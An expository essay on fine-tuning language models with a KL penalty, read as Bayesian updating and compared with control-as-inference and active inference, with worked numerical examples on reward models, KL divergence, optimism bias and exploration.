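# Fine-tuning with a KL penalty as Bayesian updating, and whether it gives a predictor preferences

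## Predictors, fine-tuning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the behavior of a language model, a neural network that predicts text. Developers score texts that the network produces and adjust it to make high-scoring texts more probable, with a penalty for drifting from its original predictions. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. OpenAI used the method with human judgments of text in 2019, and used it again in 2022 to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

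The same procedure can also be described as a change of belief, with the original predictions as the prior and the scores as evidence. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats an organism's preferences as a kind of expectation. Together, these ideas suggest that fine-tuning might give a mere predictor something like preferences.

### A language model as a distribution over texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 at the start of a text, gives "cat" 0.05 after "The", and gives "slept" 0.1 after "The cat". Its probability for "The cat slept" is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning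 Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the general rule as a product of this kind:

π(x₁x₂…xₙ) = π(x₁) × π(x₂ | x₁) × … × π(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Every possible text gets a probability this way, so the network defines a probability distribution over texts. A program generates text by drawing the next token at random according to the network's probabilities, appending it, and repeating.

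In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. They minimize a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 for a token the model gave a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one it gave 0.01, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. The result is a base model, written π0.

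That objective takes no account of a text's quality. Internet text contains insults, private data and false claims, and Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that the training objective gives a model an incentive to imitate these too. Imitating internet text also makes the model less useful. A base model may answer a question, or it may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

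### Comparisons, a reward model and a penalized reward

Developers usually start the repair with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good replies to sample prompts and training continues on those replies. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that this stage uses the same next-token objective as pretraining. The resulting network is therefore still a text predictor, though of a much narrower and better-behaved collection of text. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

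Written demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone there is no single correct reply to demonstrate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two replies is much easier than writing an ideal one. In their example, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and the latest sources are worth checking. The person marks the second reply as better, and that comparison is one data point. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such comparisons to adjust the model, in three steps.

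For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairwise comparisons. In the 2019 study, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four replies, because people in early trials found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. These judgments are still noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues made the four-way choices themselves for two of their tasks, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

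**A reward model.** Developers then fit a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, the reward r. The usual assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices through their difference:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that people choose A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Only the difference between rewards affects the prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues could add a constant to every reward to make the labelers' own demonstrations average zero. When they trained reward models on some labelers' choices and tested them on others', the models correctly predicted about 70% of the new labelers' choices. The reward is a rough estimate of what people like, and its errors carry over into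 anything that relies on it.

**Reinforcement learning.** The language model now produces replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make the high-scoring replies more probable. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one update. The score that the algorithm works with has a second term:

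r(x) − β log( π(x) / π0(x) )

Here π is the model in training, x is a text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a text has become eight times as probable as under the original model, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.08, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the text's reward by about 0.21.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the output varied, and it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. The third reason, which matters most for a Bayesian reading, is that it keeps the text coherent and on topic. In their style experiments, the labelers judged only whether a continuation had the desired style, such as cheerfulness, and the researchers relied on the penalty for the rest. The definition of a good text therefore came partly from the original model and partly from the labelers. After fine-tuning with 5,000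 human comparisons, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

In theoretical treatments, the penalty measures drift from the base model. But Ouyang and colleagues measured drift from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues describe as the typical choice. Such a "prior" already reflects many human opinions about how a reply should look.

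Practice has also changed since 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same main title as the survey, says that people now use "RLHF" loosely for several overlapping methods. One of them, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. When a program can check the result, as with mathematics or code, developers can base the reward on that check. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe with eight stages, puts RLHF last and uses it for open-ended qualities that no program can verify. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on such training, developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work.

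### What the KL divergence measures

The average of that log ratio, taken over the texts that the fine-tuned model writes, is the KL divergence of π from π0. For any two distributions P and Q,

D(P, Q) = the sum over all x of P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The result is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Order matters, because P does the averaging.

Suppose a base model answers a prompt politely half the time and rudely half the time, and a fine-tuned model answers it politely 90% of the time and rudely 10% of the time. With the fine-tuned model first, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, using natural logarithms. With the base model first, it is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

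The gap widens if the fine-tuned model stops being rude altogether. The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, with the fine-tuned model first. It is infinite with the base model first, because the base model still produces rude replies, to which the fine-tuned model assigns zero probability.

In RLHF, the fine-tuned model is the first argument of the KL divergence, so the penalty is much smaller for selecting among texts the base model already tends to write than for producing texts it almost never would. Dropping half of what the base model would have written adds a penalty of at most 0.69β. If half of the fine-tuned model's replies are a text to which the base model gave one chance in a million, the penalty is about 6.2β.

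In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 8 on continuations of only 24 tokens. At that divergence, the fine-tuned model assigns its own continuations about 3,000 times the probability that the original model assigned them, on a geometric average.

### Policy and generative model

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model already fits this definition, with the prompt as the situation and the continuation as the action. Ziegler and colleagues treat their base model as a policy before any training on rewards. How much text counts as one action is partly a matter of convention. Ouyang and colleagues treat the whole reply as one action, after which the episode ends, while *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) models generation as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism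 for a chain of decisions.

The same network is also a generative model, meaning a model of how some data is distributed that can be used to draw new samples. The two descriptions share the same mathematics but differ in what counts as good performance. When prompted for the name of a bird, a good generative model outputs "robin", "sparrow" and "heron" about as often as people do, whereas the best policy outputs "robin" every time if it scores even slightly higher than the other names.

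Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the trouble with plain reward maximization starts with treating a language model as a policy when it ought to remain a generative model. They concede that someone who wants a summary of a document may care only about the best one. They answer that the spread of a model's outputs carries information about its uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often a poor one. That seems right for many uses, but it shows only that variety is useful, and a designer could in principle include variety in the reward.

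### Bayes' rule as reweighting

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise probabilities when we learn a new fact. The probability of each possibility before we learn the fact is its prior. We multiply each prior by the probability of the fact if that possibility were true. We then divide each product by the sum of all the products to get the posterior probabilities, which add up to one.

Suppose a model answers a prompt in one of three ways, and a reader approves of the answer. We want to infer which of the three answers the model gave.

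| Answer | Prior | Chance of approval | Product | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Vague | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Rude | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The helpful answer has tripled in probability, and the rude one has fallen to a third of what it was. The vague answer is still the most likely because it was so common to begin with. Halving every approval rate would not change the last column, since only the ratios between the rates matter. Reweighting would also leave an answer with a prior of zero at zero, however much readers liked it.

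Korbak and colleagues show that the distribution that maximizes the penalized objective is a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and an exponential of the reward as the evidence.

### Predictions that lead to action

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew largely out of the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) describes two ways a system can reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it observes. It can change its model until the predictions fit the data, which is perception, or change the world until the data fit the predictions, which is action. Someone who expects to be warm and feels cold can conclude that the room is cold, or can light the stove. *Active inference and speech motor control* gives the example of grasping a cup, in which the brain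 predicts how the cup would feel in the hand and the muscles contract until the prediction comes true. To produce sensible behavior, some predictions must describe what the organism needs, whether or not it is likely. The theory calls these predictions prior preferences. In *Your brain does not perceive reality, it predicts it*, Parr acknowledges that some critics consider the theory's central principle unfalsifiable.

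The terms "policy" and "generative model" have different meanings in active inference and machine learning. In active inference, a policy is a sequence of actions an organism might take, and a generative model consists of a prior over hidden causes and a rule for how those causes produce observations. A language model is a generative model in the looser machine-learning sense. Showing that it also models a world beyond its text, and can act on that world, requires separate evidence.

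*Predictive Minds* (2023) connects the two literatures. It starts from the common assumption that language models are passive because they have learned only to predict text. Active inference casts doubt on this reasoning, because in that theory the same objective governs an organism's predictions and its actions. Three questions then arise about fine-tuning with a KL penalty. Is it actually a Bayesian update, or does only the ideal solution of the objective look like one? Does it give the network preferences, or only change which texts are probable? If it does give the network preferences, does that make it an agent, meaning something that acts to bring about what it expects?

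## Choosing actions by inference, 2003 to 2020

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to choose actions, such as the torques in a robot's joints or the fuel flow in a jet engine. A control problem has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule, called the dynamics, that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The designer assigns penalties or rewards and looks for the actions with the best total.

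Inference works back from evidence to its probable causes. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, point out that choosing actions is mathematically equivalent to inference in the best-known case, steering a linear system at quadratic cost. That problem reduces to Kalman smoothing, a standard way of reconstructing a moving object's path from noisy measurements. From 2003 onwards, researchers extended the idea to many more problems. They asked which action is probable, given that things turn out well, instead of which action is best.

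### Success as evidence

In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treats actions as hidden variables, each with a prior probability. Planning then means computing the posterior distribution over actions, given that the system reaches its goal within a set number of steps.

Suppose a robot that wanders at random is equally likely to turn left or right at a junction. After a left turn it reaches its charger within ten steps 10% of the time, and after a right turn 40% of the time. If we hear that it reached the charger in that time, Bayes' rule gives an 80% probability that it turned right. A planner does the same calculation before the robot has moved and uses the result to pick a turn.

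Success is all or nothing in this scheme. Most control problems involve degrees of success, and an action may also have drawbacks of its own.

### Paying to change the odds

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, introduced a class of problems that allows for both. Each problem in the class comes with passive dynamics, meaning the way the system behaves if nobody steers it. The controller does not choose from a menu of actions such as "left" and "right". It sets the probabilities of the next states directly, and it pays for the change:

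cost of a step = cost of the current state + D(controlled probabilities, passive probabilities)

D is the KL divergence, with the controlled probabilities as its first argument. The controller can make any possible transition more or less likely, but it cannot use a transition whose passive probability is zero, so it cannot jump straight to the goal.

Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin toss. The passive coin is fair, heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Ruling out heads would have a KL cost of 0.69, and leaving the coin alone would have an average cost of 0.5. The best choice is to bias the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, for a total cost of 0.38. To find this bias, we multiply each passive probability by exp(−cost), which gives 0.5 × 0.37 for heads and 0.5 × 1 for tails, and divide each result by their sum.

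With many steps, the controller also has to count the costs that lie beyond the next state. Todorov defines the desirability of a state as exp(−v), where v is the total cost of behaving optimally from there on. The best controlled probability of each next state is its passive probability times its desirability, again divided by the sum. The desirabilities themselves satisfy a linear equation:

desirability of a state = exp(−its cost) × average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics

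An ordinary control problem requires a search over actions at every state. Todorov's method instead solves linear equations, which standard software can do quickly. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, it estimated the length of the shortest path from every router to a destination about five times faster than dynamic programming, the usual exact technique. Rounding the estimates down gave the exact lengths.

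Kappen and colleagues applied the KL divergence to whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states. Let p0 be the passive distribution over trajectories, p the controlled one, and R the total state cost of a trajectory. The controller wants to minimize

D(p, p0) + average of R under p

The two terms combine into the average, under p, of log( p / (p0 × exp(−R)) ). Let Z be the sum of p0 × exp(−R) over all trajectories, and let p* be the probability distribution p0 × exp(−R) / Z. The cost becomes D(p, p*) − log Z. The controller cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the cost is lowest when p = p*. The optimal behavior is the passive behavior reweighted by exp(−cost). Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same structure, with the base model in place of the passive dynamics and reward in place of negative cost.

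One of their examples is a stag hunt, a game about the risks of cooperation. Two hunters start on a five-by-five grid with a hare in each corner and a stag in the middle. One hunter can catch a hare, which is worth 2, but catching the stag, which is worth 10, takes both. The passive dynamics are a random walk, and the researchers divide the rewards by a parameter that plays the role of β. When this parameter is 10, staying close to the random walk matters most, and each hunter goes for a hare. When it is 0.1, the rewards matter most, and the hunters meet at the stag. The strength of the penalty therefore determines both what the hunters pursue and how hard they pursue it.

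Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that many control problems fall outside this class, because no choice of passive dynamics turns their costs into a KL divergence. The class is also unusual because Todorov's controller can change the probabilities of chance outcomes by incurring a higher control cost, whereas a gambler can decide whether to bet but has no such way to improve the odds.

### The optimality variable

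Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial that became the standard reference, sets out the method for problems in which actions and dynamics are separate. At each time step he adds a variable that is 1 if the step was "optimal" and 0 if it was not. Its probability depends on the reward:

probability that the step is optimal, given the state and action = exp(reward)

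Nobody observes this variable. It is a device for turning rewards into evidence, whereas active inference writes the wanted outcome into the prior. Since a probability cannot exceed one, the formula needs rewards of zero or less, which we can ensure by subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them. Levine also notes that we can drop the variable and use exp(reward) as a weight. We divide rewards by a temperature, which is the same as β, to set how strongly they count.

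Suppose a walker comes to a fork and is equally likely, in advance, to go either way. The right-hand path has a reward of −1. The left-hand path splits again into a dry lane with a reward of 0 and a bog with a reward of −3, and the walker is equally likely to take either. We then condition on every step having been optimal. The probabilities that the separate steps were optimal multiply, so conditioning weights each route by the exponential of its total reward.

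| Route | Prior | exp(reward) | Product | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.184 | 0.41 |
| Left, then lane | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.56 |
| Left, then bog | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.03 |

A walker needs a rule for each fork rather than a list of whole routes, and Levine derives one by working backwards. The chance of success from the second fork is the average of 1.00 and 0.05, or 0.525. On the right-hand path from the first fork, it is 0.37. At each fork, Bayes' rule reweights the prior probability of each action by the chance of success after it. The walker then turns left at the first fork with probability 0.59 and takes the lane at the second with probability 0.95. The logarithm of the chance of success plays the role of value in reinforcement learning, which is the total reward expected from a given state.

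Levine gives every action the same prior probability. He says this loses no generality, because any other prior can be included in the reward by adding its logarithm. Doubling an action's prior probability has the same effect on its posterior as raising its reward by 0.69. We therefore cannot tell from the walker's behavior alone whether the walker likes the left-hand path or merely tends to take it. The same ambiguity arises when we ask whether a language model's expectations amount to preferences.

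### Assuming good luck

Now suppose that fog, not the walker, determines whether the left-hand path leads to the lane or the bog. The table does not change, and the posterior still favors turning left. But left is now the worse choice, because it leads to the bog half the time and so has an average reward of −1.5, compared with −1 on the right.

Conditioning on success changes the probability of everything that affects success, including where the fog leads. In the posterior, the fog leads to the lane 95% of the time. Levine describes the result as an agent that acts as though it had some control over the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. Todorov's controller does have that control, so exact inference gives the right answer in his problems, but a walker in fog does not. Levine warns that this behavior is risk-seeking, because a single very good outcome can outweigh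 several likely and terrible ones.

The size of the error depends on how we condition. For example, an agent can choose between two actions, Safe and Gamble. Safe always gives a return (total reward) of 1. Gamble gives 2 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise, for an average of −4.3. The prior probability of Gamble is 0.1, and β is 1.

| Rule | Weight of Safe | Weight of Gamble | Probability of Gamble |
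| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition on a return of 2 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1 |
| Weight trajectories by exp(return) | 0.9 × exp(1) = 2.45 | 0.1 × (0.1 × exp(2) + 0.9 × exp(−5)) = 0.074 | about 0.03 |
| Maximize expected reward with a KL penalty | 0.9 × exp(1) = 2.45 | 0.1 × exp(−4.3) = 0.0014 | about 0.0006 |

If we learn that a player received 2, we can be certain that the player gambled, since Safe never pays that much. This is a sound inference about a past choice, but using it to choose an action selects a bet that loses 90% of the time. The same problem can arise in later models that generate behavior to match a requested return.

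Weighting trajectories by exp(return) is milder, because the sum still includes the many lost gambles. Even so, Gamble is about 50 times as probable as it is under expected reward. In the posterior, a player who gambles wins 99% of the time.

With β at 1, this optimism does little harm, since Gamble still ends up below its prior of 0.1. But if we lower β to 0.1, weighting by exp(return) gives Gamble a probability of 0.996, while maximizing expected reward with a KL penalty drives it to practically zero. So the two rules disagree more when the penalty is weaker, and someone who lowered β to get closer to pure reward maximization would get reckless play from exact conditioning.

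None of this arises if every action has only one possible result. A language model writing a single reply meets that condition if the reward is a fixed function of the text, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. But when a model searches the web, runs code on a busy server or waits for a user to answer, the same action can have different results. The base model conditioned on success can then be very different from the policy with the best penalized reward.

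### Holding the world fixed

Levine's remedy is to let inference change only the agent's action probabilities. He uses variational inference, which replaces a posterior with the closest match from a simpler set of distributions. He requires every distribution in that set to use the true starting state and dynamics.

We then look for the member of the set with the smallest KL divergence from the exact posterior over trajectories. Both distributions contain the true dynamics as a factor, so those factors cancel in the ratio between them. What remains to be maximized is

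average of [ total reward − the sum over steps of log( new probability of the action / prior probability of the action ) ]

The average is over real-world trajectories, both lucky and unlucky. With β at 1, this is expected reward with a KL penalty. If the prior is uniform, as in Levine's presentation, the penalty becomes a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the agent's choices, and the method is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

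The variational method changes how an agent values an uncertain next state. Under exact conditioning, the value is the logarithm of the average of exp(value), which depends mostly on the best outcomes, so Gamble is worth −0.29. The variational method uses the plain average instead, which makes Gamble worth −4.3. It also lowers the probability of turning left in the fog from 0.59 to 0.38.

Levine admits that freezing the dynamics is "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from straightforward inference, then shows that it follows from a standard variational procedure. But the designer must first decide which factors to freeze, because Bayes' rule doesn't distinguish what an agent controls from what happens to it. Without that distinction, inference can produce a policy that assumes good luck.

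Reinforcement learning on language models has this distinction built into its setup. The model acts, the environment responds, possibly at random, and training averages over the resulting rewards. As long as the KL penalty applies only to the model's own tokens, this is the objective with the dynamics held fixed. When the environment is random, the optimum is only the closest approximation to the exact posterior given success that an agent can carry out.

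### Unknown odds

Unlike the player facing Gamble, who knows the odds, a reinforcement learner usually has to discover them, and the best way to do so may be to try something that looks unpromising. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that the popular framework accounts for chance in the world but not for the learner's own ignorance, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty.

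Their simplest example has one unknown action. In a version with 100 actions, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to 100 always give 0.999. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the learner considers the two equally likely. With many rounds to play, the learner should try action 2 straight away. If the reward is 2, the learner has found the best action and can choose it in every later round. If the reward is −2, the learner gets 3 less than action 1 would have given in that round, and never needs to try action 2 again.

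An agent that weights actions by exp(expected reward / β) does badly here. The expected reward of action 2 is zero, while each of the other 99 actions has an expected reward of about 1. Starting from a uniform prior, the agent tries action 2 about once in 270 rounds with β at 1, and about once in two million with β at 0.1. Raising β makes the choice more random, but even a completely random agent picks action 2 only once in 100 rounds.

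O'Donoghue and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start. The best possible strategy has an average regret of 1.5, whatever the number of actions. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, has an average regret of 2. It draws one possible world at random from the learner's current beliefs and acts as if it were real, so it soon draws the world in which action 2 is good. The regret of soft Q-learning, the standard algorithm of the inference framework, grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

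A second test, DeepSea, requires a long run of correct moves. An agent starts at the top left of a square grid and drops one row per step, moving either left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent has to go right every time to reach it. On a grid with 20 rows, an agent that moves at random would find the reward about once in a million attempts. O'Donoghue and colleagues ran soft Q-learning on grids of increasing size, first with exact tables and then with small neural networks. In both cases it scaled poorly as the grid grew, while Thompson sampling scaled well.

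They propose fixing this with K-learning, an algorithm O'Donoghue introduced in 2018. It weights an action by the average of the exponential of its value over all the worlds the agent considers possible, rather than by the exponential of its expected value. For action 2 with β at 0.1, that is the average of exp(20) and exp(−20), which is far larger than the exp(10) of action 1. The agent now picks action 2 on its first turn with 99% probability. In larger problems, the algorithm approximates this average by adding a bonus to actions the agent has seldom tried, and the bonus shrinks with experience. On the example with one unknown action, its regret is at most 2.2, and on DeepSea it scales about as well as Thompson sampling.

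This is the same kind of optimistic average that made Gamble look attractive, but here the agent is optimistic about an unknown fact, and acting on that optimism yields useful information. Trying action 2 reveals a fact that stays true in every later round, whereas losing at Gamble teaches the player nothing, because the odds were already known and the next draw is independent.

O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that the inference framework's algorithms are easy to implement, combine well with neural networks and perform very well where exploration is not the bottleneck, but they object to taking its vocabulary literally. In soft Q-learning, the "posterior probability that an action is optimal" generally bears no close relation to the probability that the action is best, given what the learner has seen. K-learning narrows that gap, and the researchers prove a bound on the KL divergence between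 the two distributions, which ensures that the learner eventually tries any action that might be optimal. They leave open whether K-learning would work as well in large problems, where a network has to generalize from one situation to another.

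## Preferences as prior beliefs in active inference, from 2009

Control as inference keeps the reward and treats it as evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) tried to do without a reward. They trained a simulated agent to predict the behavior they wanted, then let it act to make its predictions come true.

### A car that expects to reach the top

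Their test was the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope from the bottom, so it must first back up the opposite hill and use the momentum from coming down. A reinforcement learner would typically get a reward at the top and use it to work out the value of every other position and speed.

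Friston and colleagues trained their agent in two stages. In the first, they added artificial forces to the landscape, tuned so that the car always ended up at the parking spot. Over 16 trials with random pushes, the agent learned to predict how the car would move, but did not control it. In the second stage, the researchers removed the artificial forces, switched learning off and gave the agent control of the engine. Its model still predicted the motion it had learned, and it acted only to reduce the difference between predicted and sensed motion. The car backed up the far slope, drove to the parking spot and stayed there, even when the researchers added a varying wind.

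The agent had no reward or value function. Friston and colleagues concede that critics could accuse them of doing the hard work themselves when they built the training landscape. They reply that the agent just has to optimize a model of its sensations, and that only the experimenters have desired states in mind. That may be true of the agent, but the researchers still specified a goal when they tuned the artificial forces, because they minimized the divergence between the positions where the car settled and a distribution of positions they had chosen. *What is value*, a later paper, generalizes the approach by replacing the cost functions of control theory with prior beliefs.

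### Fixed priors

In the 2009 model, the balance between revising a prediction and acting to fulfill it depends on the model's confidence, measured as precision (the inverse of the variance).

Suppose a body's model predicts a temperature of 37°C and its sensors read 35°C. The Bayesian estimate is an average of the two, weighted by their precision. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 degree and the sensors 0.1, the estimate is 35.02°C, close to the sensor reading. If the standard deviations are swapped, the estimate is 36.98°C. Nearly all of the mismatch with the sensors then remains, and only action, such as shivering or putting on a coat, can remove it.

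Friston and colleagues lowered the precision of the car's prediction step by step after training. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. At lower precision it kept rocking at the bottom of the valley, and at the lowest it no longer acted against gravity. The content of the prediction stayed the same throughout, but it guided action only while it was precise enough to outweigh the evidence.

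That resistance makes the agent's perception less accurate. The body in the second case estimates its own temperature almost two degrees too high. Similarly, in the car example, the agent countered the wind through action but did not perceive it. These errors are part of why an agent built this way acts well.

Learning can also weaken an expectation over time. After a night at 35°C, an ordinary predictor would start to treat 35°C as normal, and a body that relied on it would stop shivering. A fixed prior does not adapt with experience. If the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 37°C and a standard deviation of 0.5, the surprise (negative log probability) of a 35°C reading is 8 higher than that of a 37°C reading, on the hundredth night as on the first. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, use body temperature to explain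 that "surprise" in this theory means only what is both unexpected and undesirable.

The mountain car's prior was fixed because the researchers had switched learning off, though they remark that it would have been interesting to watch the agent adapt to the real landscape. With learning on, the agent might have come to predict that cars roll to the bottom of valleys.

### Expected free energy

The mountain-car agent responds to the mismatch it senses at each moment. An agent that compares plans has to judge outcomes it has not yet observed. Later versions of the theory therefore score each policy, meaning a sequence of actions, by its expected free energy. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise that an agent can calculate from its own model, and the expected version extends the idea to future observations. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*,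 give a definition that amounts to

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − expected information gain

Lower is better. Risk is the KL divergence from the outcomes the agent predicts under a policy to the outcomes it prefers:

risk = D(predicted outcomes, preferred outcomes)

For example, an agent in a cold room can light the stove or sit still. The preferred distribution gives "warm" a probability of 0.95 and "cold" 0.05. Lighting the stove leads to warmth with probability 0.9, so its risk is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.05) = 0.02. Sitting still leads to warmth with probability 0.2, so its risk is 1.91. If there are no other terms, the agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to exp(−risk), so it lights the stove 87% of the time.

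A guaranteed warm room would have a risk of 0.05, slightly worse than the stove, because the preferred distribution includes a 5% chance of cold. Risk is lowest when the predictions match the preferences exactly. It equals the average surprise of the predicted outcomes, measured under the preferred distribution, minus their entropy. All else equal, more varied outcomes therefore lower the risk, so an agent that minimizes risk would choose the stove over the guaranteed warm room, whereas a reward maximizer would always take the guaranteed warm room.

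The other two terms concern information. Ambiguity measures how poorly observations reveal the state of the world, so it falls if the person turns on a lamp and can see whether the stove is lit. Expected information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about how the world works, for instance by trying an unfamiliar knob. These terms give the agent a reason to investigate. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the popular form of control as inference lacks such a reason.

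### Beliefs, preferences and habits

An agent of this kind has beliefs that predict what will happen after each action. In the scheme Murray-Smith and colleagues describe, these beliefs consist of a forward model, which predicts how states change, and an observation model, which predicts what the sensors will register in each state. The agent uses observations to correct its estimates of the state it is in. It scores its plans using prior preferences, a distribution over wanted states or observations.

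It can also have habits. In this theory, a habit is a prior over policies, and an agent combines it with the scores in the usual Bayesian way:

probability of a policy = habit × exp(−expected free energy), divided by the sum over all policies

*Active inference and learning* describes how an agent might acquire habits. If goal-directed planning keeps leading to the same move in the same state, the agent can learn the mapping from one state to the next and follow it without planning.

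Suppose the person in the cold room lights the stove every evening, and this habit gives that policy a prior probability of 0.8. We can then compare this person's probability of lighting the stove with that of someone without the habit.

| | Stove works | Stove has no fuel, and the person knows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No habit | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Habit of lighting the stove | 0.96 | 0.80 |

When the stove works, the two people behave much alike. When it has no fuel, lighting it leads to warmth no more often than sitting still does, so preferences no longer favor either policy, but the habit still favors lighting it. We can therefore tell a habit from a preference by changing what the action achieves, in a way the agent knows about, and seeing whether the behavior changes too. Watching the person on ordinary evenings would not distinguish the two, just as watching Levine's walker could not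 tell us whether the walker liked the left-hand path.

Not every model includes all three. Torresan and colleagues set the prior over policies directly from expected free energy, so their agents have no separate habits.

### Where the two frameworks put value

Active inference and control as inference both start from a model of the world that has no goals, and both then have to add them. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) wrote the two in a common notation to see how they differ. Control as inference adds a variable for whether each step was optimal and leaves the rest of the model alone. Active inference biases the model toward valuable observations instead of adding a variable.

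A thermometer in a cold room illustrates the difference. In control as inference, the model makes a low reading probable, and a separate optimality variable marks it as a failure. In active inference, as Millidge and colleagues present it, the model itself makes a high reading probable.

To find out how much active inference differs from control as inference, Millidge and colleagues built a variant of active inference that biases the likelihood rather than the prior over observations. The likelihood gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. If the biased likelihood equals the probability that a step is optimal, the variant has the same objective as control as inference in problems where the agent can see the full state. But because the variant's observation model now encodes the reward, it can no longer represent what the sensors would show in each state, while control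 as inference can represent both. The researchers describe this limitation as the loss of a degree of freedom.

Where value is placed also affects exploration. With value in a prior over observations, the objective includes expected information gain, so the agent looks for observations that would change its beliefs. Control as inference puts value in a likelihood, and its objective lacks that term. Its agents explore only by acting more randomly, though they do favor states that produce clear observations. If an active inference agent faced two doors and a sign showing which one is locked, it would have a reason to read the sign apart from the benefit of choosing the right door.

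Millidge and colleagues connect the technical difference to a philosophical one. Control as inference fits the common view in machine learning that perception should give an accurate picture of the world, which a separate process then uses to plan. In their account, active inference makes biased perception part of acting well.

That description suits the mountain car better than it suits some later agents. Torresan and colleagues give their agents an ordinary model of how states change and produce observations, with no bias toward the goal in either part. The preferred distribution affects only how the agent scores policies. An agent like this can accurately predict that it will be cold while preferring to be warm.

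### One target for perception and action

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, took the opposite direction and merged beliefs and preferences completely. Friston and Parr were among the authors. They define a single quantity for an agent to minimize:

D(actual distribution, target distribution)

The actual and target distributions both cover every variable in the system, including the agent's sensory inputs and internal representations. The target distribution serves as both the agent's model of the world and its preferences.

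If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, the agent can lower the divergence only by changing its representations to fit them. The procedure then reduces to ordinary variational inference, which is perception. If the agent can influence its inputs, it can also lower the divergence by acting to bring about inputs that are probable under the target, which makes the world fit its beliefs.

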